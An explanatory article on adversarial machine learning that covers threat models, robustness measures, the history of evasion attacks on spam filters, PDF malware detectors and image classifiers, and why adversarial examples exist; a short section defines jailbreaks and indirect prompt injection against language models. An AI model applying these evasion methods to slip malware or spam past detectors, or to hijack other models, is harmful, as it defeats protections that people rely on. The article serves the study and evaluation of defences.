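# Measuring the risk of adversarial failure in machine learning models

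## What is an adversarial example, and what does robustness mean?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. Much of it concerns the adversarial example, an input that someone has chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Often this is a slightly changed version of an input that the model gets right. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign might make a model read it as a speed limit sign. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer under such changes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea of adversarial examples through work on spam filters in 2004 and date its arrival in neural networks to 2013.

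Ordinary testing, which counts errors on randomly drawn inputs, is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows how much it can miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker instead searches for a failing case, and a model with excellent test accuracy may have one close to almost every input.

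Researchers have measured robustness in several ways. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, list six quantities and observe that the field has never agreed on which of them represents robustness. Some notation is needed to distinguish such quantities.

### Images, loss and gradients

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model f computes a probability for each class from x and answers with the most probable class. The loss measures how bad these probabilities are, given the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, or about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient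 of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. An attacker can use this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss rises, without touching the model's internal weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss using the gradient with respect to the weights.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation d is the vector the attacker adds to the input x, so the model receives x + d. A norm measures the size of d. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of d, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. For a four-pixel image and d = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04.

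The L-infinity and L2 norms of the same change can differ widely. Changing every pixel of the 784-pixel picture by 0.04 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.04 but an L2 norm of 0.04 × √784 = 1.12. A limit in one norm therefore allows quite different pictures from a limit in the other. A common limit in image research is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale that most image files use.

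Limiting the size of a change is meant to keep the right answer fixed. If someone paints over a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", nobody has fooled it. A small norm is a convenient stand-in for "still a cat", but in some fields it is the wrong one. For example, the author of a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided that it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them on the grounds that a model which fails even under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Passing the norm test, however, is little evidence that a model can cope with a sticker on a road sign.

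### The threat model

A claim of robustness has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities (what the attacker may change) and available computation. Carlini and colleagues use the first three. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add the fourth in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reasoning that real attacks require resources.

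An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack on a classifier C as successful when C(x') ≠ y, where x' is the altered input and y is the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds when C(x') = y*, the class that the attacker picked. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model will look at least as safe when testers count only targeted successes. Sometimes one direction of error matters most. People who run a malware detector, for example, worry much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

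The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model, including its weights and any built-in defence, and black-box access, where the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Many gray-box cases fall in between. A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example on their own model and try it on the target. If it fools the target too, the example is said to transfer. Evaluators usually assume white-box access even where real attackers would lack it, because robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, and a defence that depends on secrecy stops working once attackers learn the secret.

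The allowed changes are usually those within a norm limit around each test image. This part of the threat model also excludes attackers who can tamper with the training data or rewrite the weights, since they don't need adversarial examples. The last part is the attacker's budget, measured in computing time, queries or attempts. Papers often use "perturbation budget" to mean the size limit on d instead, which belongs under allowed changes.

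Nobody could refute a claim of robustness without these four parts. Suppose the makers of a defence claim that it withstands perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues hold that a critic who breaks it with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim. As the arithmetic above shows, such a perturbation on a 784-pixel image can have an L2 norm of nearly 2.8, which is outside the claimed limit. Results from different threat models also cannot be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calls attack success rates "meaningful only under a defined threat model".

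### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

The ordinary risk of a model is its average loss:

E[loss(f(x), y)]

where E stands for the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution. Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside the average:

E[max over allowed d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their approach to both attack and defence on this expression. It defines adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat adversarial risk as a proxy for the largest loss on any input that the data distribution can produce. Because adversarial risk is an average, it can be low even when that largest loss is very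 high.

Adversarial risk is harder to measure than ordinary risk because of the "max" in its definition. We can estimate ordinary risk by averaging the loss over a sample of inputs, but finding the maximum requires searching every allowed perturbation, and Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of one small digit image at over 10^200. In practice, an attack returns the worst perturbation it has found, so it gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, which may be well below the true value.

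### Four quantities on one input

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ordinary risk is the error rate, and adversarial risk is one minus the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation. The risk measured with an attack is at most the true adversarial risk, so the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

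The minimum distortion of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Measuring it doesn't require choosing a perturbation size in advance. Researchers report the mean or median over many inputs. Robust accuracy at a given size is the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose minimum distortion is larger than that size. Researchers can therefore calculate robust accuracy at every size from the full distribution of minimum distortions, but not from the mean alone.

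*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines failure probability as the probability that a model fails on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, rather than chosen by an attacker. The distribution might, for instance, be uniform over all perturbations within a norm limit. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so it depends on both the attack and the model.

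An invented example shows how far these can differ. Take an image of two pixels and allow each pixel to change by up to 0.10 in either direction, so the possible perturbations (d1, d2) form a square with sides of 0.2. Model A is wrong only in a tiny patch of that square, where d1 and d2 are both between 0.020 and 0.022. Its loss rises steadily towards the patch from every side. Model B is wrong wherever d1 is 0.06 or more, and its loss is flat up to that edge. The attack starts from the unchanged image and follows the gradient in small steps that increase the loss.

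| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every change up to 0.10? | No | No | Neither |
| Minimum distortion (L-infinity) | 0.02 | 0.06 | B |
| Failure probability (even spread up to 0.10) | 0.01% | 20% | A |
| Success rate of the gradient attack | 100% | 0% | B |

The failure probabilities are ratios of areas. Model A's patch covers 0.002 × 0.002 out of 0.2 × 0.2, or one part in 10,000, and model B's strip is 0.04 wide out of 0.2, or one part in five. The 0% in the last row is misleading. A fifth of all allowed perturbations fool model B, but the attack misses them all because the gradient at its starting point is zero, which gives it no direction to move in. An attack that tries 50 random perturbations instead would reverse the ranking, with a success rate of about 0.5% against model A and above 99.99% against model B. Robust accuracy is just as sensitive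 to the chosen perturbation limit. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.10, model B passes and model A fails.

Which measure to prefer depends on what the model will face. Webb and colleagues object that minimum distortion conveys little about how common adversarial examples are. Model A illustrates this, since its failures are close to the input but very rare. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the proportion of failing perturbations is the more practical measure when nobody is attacking the model, because it is then enough to keep that proportion below an acceptable level. A camera in bad weather is one such case. The rarity of model A's failures does not protect it against an attacker with white-box access, who can search for them directly.

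### What changes with language models

Attacks on language models go by other names. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also count a direct kind in which the user types the text. The threat models differ because a jailbreaker is the user and controls the whole request, whereas someone who plants an injection controls one document and has to hope the model reads it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that injection can work because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

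These attacks have no natural norm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why images had one. Whether an output is an error depends on the image, so the attacker had to stay close to the original. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the request looked like, so researchers let the attacker write anything. Counting edited letters would not help much, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

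Success is harder to define as well. A label is wrong if it differs from y, but someone has to judge whether a page of text is harmful, and reasonable people disagree. The judge can be a person or a program, often another language model, and any errors it makes affect the result. With this in mind, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, rebuild the threat model from three components: the criteria for success, a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and the conditions, which cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints. They describe the judge as an "often highly imperfect" stand-in for the criteria.

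Of the four quantities, minimum distortion has no clear meaning without a norm. No tester can check robust accuracy, because it would require the right behaviour on every text anyone could write. Failure probability is still well defined if someone states what is being sampled, which could be requests from a distribution or, because the model's output is partly random, its answers to a single request. The attack success rate requires only a set of attacks and a judge, not a norm or a complete search, and testers of language models routinely report it.

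## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to see could make leading image classifiers give wrong answers. The idea of evading a classifier was already about ten years old. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many later papers date the field's start to the results on neural networks.

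### Evading spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a cost for every change to a message. Their filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, and blocked any message whose total score exceeded a threshold. The spammer's best move is to make the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage. This is the same idea as minimum distortion, except that the change is measured by its cost instead of a norm.

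They tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. The filter ordinarily missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the filter missed 408. They also designed a second filter around the spammer's exact strategy, and it missed only 93 messages with added words.

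This spammer had full knowledge of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can only send messages and check whether the filter blocks them. They studied linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the spammer can get a message through with changes as close to the minimum as they like, and the number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature records whether a word is present, and every change counts equally, the spammer can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

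The choice of words mattered a great deal. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which adding random words to spam got only 0.04% of it delivered. Choosing words based on which messages arrived worked much better, though it took 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of effective words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. However, 150 or fewer well-chosen words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, and 30 were enough if the spammer could send test messages first.

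### The attack by Biggio and colleagues

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones. Biggio and Roli cite a detector of malicious PDF files by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. In their tests, the most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later evaded nonlinear detectors with a stronger attack.

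That attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It works on any classifier that computes a smooth score g(x), which in their case was positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x0, the attacker tries to solve:

minimise g(x) subject to distance(x, x0) ≤ dmax

The attack repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the score g fastest, and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step goes beyond dmax. Biggio and colleagues wanted the score as low as possible, not just below zero, because a slight change in the threshold would catch a file that had only just crossed it.

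They represented each PDF by how many times each of about 100 keywords appeared in it. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. One target was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade it.

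Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but their score was nearly flat over large regions, so for most malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps, as the gradient attack on model B did in the earlier two-pixel example. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that rewards similarity to known legitimate files. This gave the attack a direction to follow across the flat regions, and far more files got through, which showed that the first result had overstated the networks' robustness.

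The paper also tests whether attacks transfer from a substitute model, which the attacker trains on only 100 files labelled with the target model's outputs. Without the extra term, the evasion rate was only slightly lower than when the attacker had full knowledge of the target.

### Who showed what first

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper online at the end of 2013, after Biggio and colleagues had published theirs earlier that year. Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, describes the work as concurrent, and Biggio and Roli call it a parallel discovery. Biggio's group worked on security. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify it differently. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were nearly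 invisible.

Biggio and Roli credit the spam researchers with the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They credit their own group with the first experiment to show adversarial examples transferring, and with using gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. They also claim the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers on handwritten digits. This last claim seems to conflict with their group's 2013 paper, in which the digit classifier was a linear support vector machine and the nonlinear targets were PDF detectors.

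Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed the effect in deep networks that classify photographs, using changes that people can hardly see. They also extended earlier work on transfer by testing it between networks of different designs. Goodfellow (2017) similarly credits Biggio as the first to fool neural networks and Szegedy as the first to imperceptibly fool classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

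The two papers also measured different quantities. Biggio and colleagues counted how many malicious files got through when the attacker could add at most a set number of keywords, for limits from 0 to 50. This gives a curve of the detector's performance against the size of the change, much like robust accuracy at each size. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the minimum distortion, the smallest change that caused a misclassification. Biggio and Roli consider the curve better for judging security because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Szegedy and colleagues published only average distortions, which aren't enough to recover robust accuracy.

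### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues also found that the images that most strongly activate a single unit tend to share a visible feature, such as a diagonal stroke, and that the same is true for a random combination of units. This led them to doubt that individual units have any special meaning.

For the attack, take an image x with m pixel values that the network f classifies correctly, and pick a wrong label l. The attacker looks for the perturbation r (written d above) that solves:

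minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of r. The first condition makes this a targeted attack, and the second keeps every pixel between black and white. The problem is hard to solve directly. The label either changes or it doesn't, so a failed attempt gives no hint about which way to adjust r. The authors therefore dropped the first condition and added the loss for the wrong label to the quantity that they were minimising:

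minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Reducing the loss for the incorrect label l moves the network's output towards that label. The number c sets the weight of the penalty on the perturbation's size.

To see how c works, suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.5, and at brightness p the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−20(p − 0.6))). That probability passes one half at p = 0.6, so the smallest change that works is 0.1. With c = 15, the expression is lowest at r = 0.045, which is too small to change the answer. With c = 5, it is lowest at r = 0.155, which works but is larger than necessary. With c = 10, it is lowest at 0.1. The attacker should therefore look for the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, but in the formula they give, a smaller c produces a larger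 perturbation.

For each value of c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. This standard optimisation method uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves. It usually reaches a minimum in fewer steps than following the gradient alone. The box constraint keeps each pixel between 0 and 1.

The result is only approximate. The penalty method gives the exact solution if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, as it does in the one-pixel example. The loss of a neural network generally has many dips, and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't the lowest. If the r it finds changes the model's answer, x + r is an adversarial example, but a smaller perturbation may exist. A smaller perturbation might also produce a wrong label other than l. The distortions in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the minimum distortion,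 even though they are labelled as minimum values in one column heading.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They also attacked AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights that was trained on about 10 million YouTube images. They report that they always found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original image.

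They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel:

√(Σ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by dividing its L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.006508. If they used the same formula there, this is about 1.7 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs they printed, which they had picked at random, as "ostrich".

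On MNIST, the main targets were two sigmoid networks, whose units each apply an S-shaped function. One had two hidden layers of 100 units and the other had two of 200. Both classified every training image correctly and misclassified about 1.6% of test images. Average distortions of 0.058 for the smaller network and 0.065 for the larger one reduced their accuracy on the training images to 0%.

Multiplying 0.058 by √784, which is 28, gives an L2 norm of about 1.6. Turning two or three black pixels white would give about the same norm, but the attack can spread the change over the whole picture. The AlexNet perturbations had a larger L2 norm, about 2.5, because each photograph consists of roughly 150,000 numbers, but they were about nine times smaller per pixel. L2 norms from images of different sizes are therefore a poor guide to which change is easier to see.

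Random changes had almost no effect by comparison. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel was larger than either of the two distortions but caused no errors in either sigmoid network. Noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of images. Noise of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. These networks had a small minimum distortion and a very low failure probability under noise, like model A in the two-pixel example.

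Accuracy on ordinary test images did not predict minimum distortion. Szegedy and colleagues also trained three linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights during training. The classifier with the heaviest penalty got 20% of test images wrong, the highest error in the study, yet fooling it took the largest average distortion, 0.14. Average distortion alone would therefore rank the least accurate model as the most robust. The classifier with the lightest penalty had a test error of 7.4% and an average distortion of 0.062, close to that of the sigmoid networks. So although the paper is about deep networks, its results show a similar weakness in a model with no hidden layers.

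### Transfer between models

To measure transfer, Szegedy and colleagues distorted training images until a given model got all of them wrong, then gave the distorted images to the other models. The table shows the results for the two sigmoid networks and for a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Before distortion, the sigmoid networks made no errors on the training images and the autoencoder model got 0.57% wrong.

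| Images distorted to fool | Distortion per pixel | Errors, 100-unit network | Errors, 200-unit network | Errors, autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, light weight decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier, medium weight decay | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear classifier, heavy weight decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
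| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder model | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (random noise) | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Szegedy and colleagues conclude that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples transfer. "Relatively large" is generous for the two sigmoid networks, where the figures are 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Still, noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, so the adversarial changes clearly carry over to some extent.

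Transfer depends heavily on the size of the change. From the first linear classifier to the third, the distortion slightly more than doubles, and the 100-unit network's error rate rises from 2% to 48.1%. Because the distortion differs between rows, we can't tell from them which model produces the most transferable examples. An attack that minimizes the change is also a harsh test of transfer, since its examples only just cross the boundary of the model they were made for.

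All of these models had learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared weaknesses. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three new sigmoid networks. Network 1 (two hidden layers of 100 units) and network 2 (layers of 123 and 456 units) learned from the first half. Network 3 had the same design as network 1 but learned from the second half. This time they distorted test images, of which each network normally misclassified about 2%. They then enlarged every perturbation to 0.1 per pixel and repeated the experiment.

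| Images distorted to fool | Given to | Errors, original size (about 0.06) | Errors, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Network 2 (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| Network 2 | Network 1 (same half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| Network 1 | Network 3 (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| Network 2 | Network 3 (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| Network 3 | Network 1 (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| Network 3 | Network 2 (other half) | 8.2% | 50% |
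| None (random noise) | Network 3 | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Adversarial examples with distortions of the original size transferred weakly to a network trained on different data. Network 3 misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for network 1, against 2.4% of images with noise of similar size. Enlarging the distortions to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. The paper gives the average enlargement as 40%, but its figures show an increase from 0.058–0.062 to 0.1, which implies 60 to 70%.

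The enlarged examples almost always fooled the other network trained on the same half of the data, so sharing training data clearly helps them transfer. But between a fifth and a half of them also fooled a network trained on the other half, so the weakness can't come only from one particular set of training images. An attacker who has neither the target model nor its training data may therefore still succeed by making the perturbation somewhat larger than their own model requires. Testers who report a transfer rate need to report the perturbation size too.

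### A limit on how far a network can amplify a change

Besides attacking networks, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that a network could amplify any change to its input. A function φ has an upper Lipschitz constant L if:

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every x and r

In other words, the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. A network passes its input through a series of layers, so the layers' limits multiply. If the first layer can at most double a change and the second can at most triple it, together they can amplify it at most sixfold.

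Most of the layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, add a fixed vector b, and set any negative results to zero. Adding b doesn't affect the distance between two outputs, and setting negative numbers to zero never increases it. The layer therefore can't increase distances by more than the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value from each small patch, don't increase distances either. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to calculate the operator norm.

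Szegedy and colleagues obtained limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these limits is about 790,000. It leaves out the network's normalisation layers, whose limit depends on their settings.

Such a large number doesn't prove that the network is fragile. A perturbation would grow that much only if it reached every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies horizontal changes by 10 and vertical ones by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every change at its original size.

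A small limit, however, would guarantee that sufficiently small perturbations can't change the answer. Suppose AlexNet's score for the correct class is 10 higher than for any other class. The output has to move by at least 10/√2, or about 7.1, before another class can tie. If L is 10, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.7 can change the answer. If L is 790,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations below about 0.000009. The attacks on AlexNet succeeded with an average L2 norm of about 2.5, so for a typical image the calculation would leave the minimum distortion uncertain by a factor of nearly 300,000. Later researchers developed certificates that narrow this gap. Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a penalty on each layer's limit during training, but didn't report testing it. They also noted that the analysis doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer.

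### Training on adversarial examples

Since adversarial examples transferred, Szegedy and colleagues thought that training on them might improve a network in general. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training images and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had a test error below 1.2% when trained this way. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, and careful use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this to about 1.3%.

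The improvement appeared only when they generated adversarial perturbations for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images. Perturbations at the higher layers seemed most useful. The gain over dropout is small, and they call the experiment preliminary. All of these error rates are for ordinary test images. A defence would have to make the network harder to attack, but the paper has no figures on whether retraining did so. Earlier that year, Biggio and colleagues had suggested adding attack samples to the training set, but they had not tried it.

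The results didn't explain how a network could classify new images so well when failures lay so close to them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and still lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any point on a line. But they had measured only how close the failures were, and they said they didn't have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

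## Why do adversarial examples exist, and how common are they?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why adversarial examples exist: isolated pockets of error, the nearly linear behaviour of networks, patterns in the data that people do not use, and the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

### Pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, and compared them with the rational numbers. The comparison isn't literally correct, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If a wrong class is ahead by some margin at x', it is also ahead everywhere in a small enough ball around x'. Every adversarial example that isn't exactly on a boundary between classes is therefore surrounded entirely by other adversarial examples, whereas a rational number always has irrational numbers arbitrarily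 close to it. For the same reason, an image that the network classifies correctly by some margin has a ball around it that contains no errors.

Continuity alone doesn't determine how large these balls are. For AlexNet, the limit on amplification described earlier guarantees a radius of only about 0.000009 when one class leads by 10. A ball that small contains no other image that 256 brightness levels can represent. So pockets might still exist in a weaker sense, as very small regions close to almost every image.

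Later evidence suggests that many of the regions are large. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved a handwritten 4 further and further in a direction computed from the gradient, and the wrong answers continued over a wide range of distances. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In some slices, an error found by a gradient attack and one found with random noise belonged to the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. Other slices looked more complicated. Isolated pockets would also make transfer hard to explain, because separately trained networks would need to have them in the same places.

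### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular. Take a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, which answers "yes" when the score is positive. A perturbation d changes the score by w·d, the sum of wᵢdᵢ over all pixels. If no pixel may change by more than e, each term is at most e|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches this maximum by giving every dᵢ the size e and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore:

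e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e‖w‖₁

To lower the score by this amount, the attacker reverses all the signs.

Suppose the image has 784 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and e is 0.1. Then ‖w‖₁ is 39.2 and the attacker can shift the score by 3.92. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the attacker's has 28 times the effect. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it would be almost 390 for a photograph with 150,000 of them.

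In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 2.94 means 95% confidence in "yes". The attack lowers that confidence to 27%, while a typical random change that also lowers the score reduces it to 94%. Ignoring the limits at black and white, the minimum distortion of this image in the L-infinity norm is 2.94/39.2 = 0.075. A random change of 0.1 per pixel would have to be 21 standard deviations from its average to have the same effect as the attack.

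A classifier's fragility depends on how large the shift is compared with the distance along w between real images of the two classes. A large value of ‖w‖₁ isn't enough to make it fragile, because doubling b and every weight doubles both the shift and the score that the attacker has to overcome. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

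Many neural networks, though nonlinear overall, consist of parts that are linear over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. If this linearity makes them vulnerable, a single-step attack that treats the network as linear should work. With the same limit of 0.25, such an attack made a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

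The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples made for the maxout network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time. The difference supports the linear account, but 54.3% is still high agreement for a model designed to be nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and they accept that linearity doesn't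 explain every shared mistake.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections to linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples. Some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and classifiers that are less linear have not turned out to be more robust. So linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but removing it doesn't get rid of them. A one-step attack can also fail on a network that an attack with more steps would break.

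### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over allowed d of y·f(x + d)] > 0

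Suppose a feature that measures a faint texture averages +0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 either way. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attack can lower its average on cats from +0.2 to −0.3, which wrongly indicates a dog. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using such a feature.

To test whether real data contain features like this, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a small perturbation (L2 norm at most 0.5) that made an ordinary network assign it to a different class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the resulting images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on nine broad classes from ImageNet,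 with an L2 limit of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, t always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every training picture of a dog was labelled "frog", the next class in CIFAR-10. A network that learned from visible shapes would classify every dog in the test set as a frog and get almost nothing right. The training pictures labelled "dog" all showed deer, so the new network could only learn to recognise dogs from something the perturbations had added to those pictures. It classified 43.7% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

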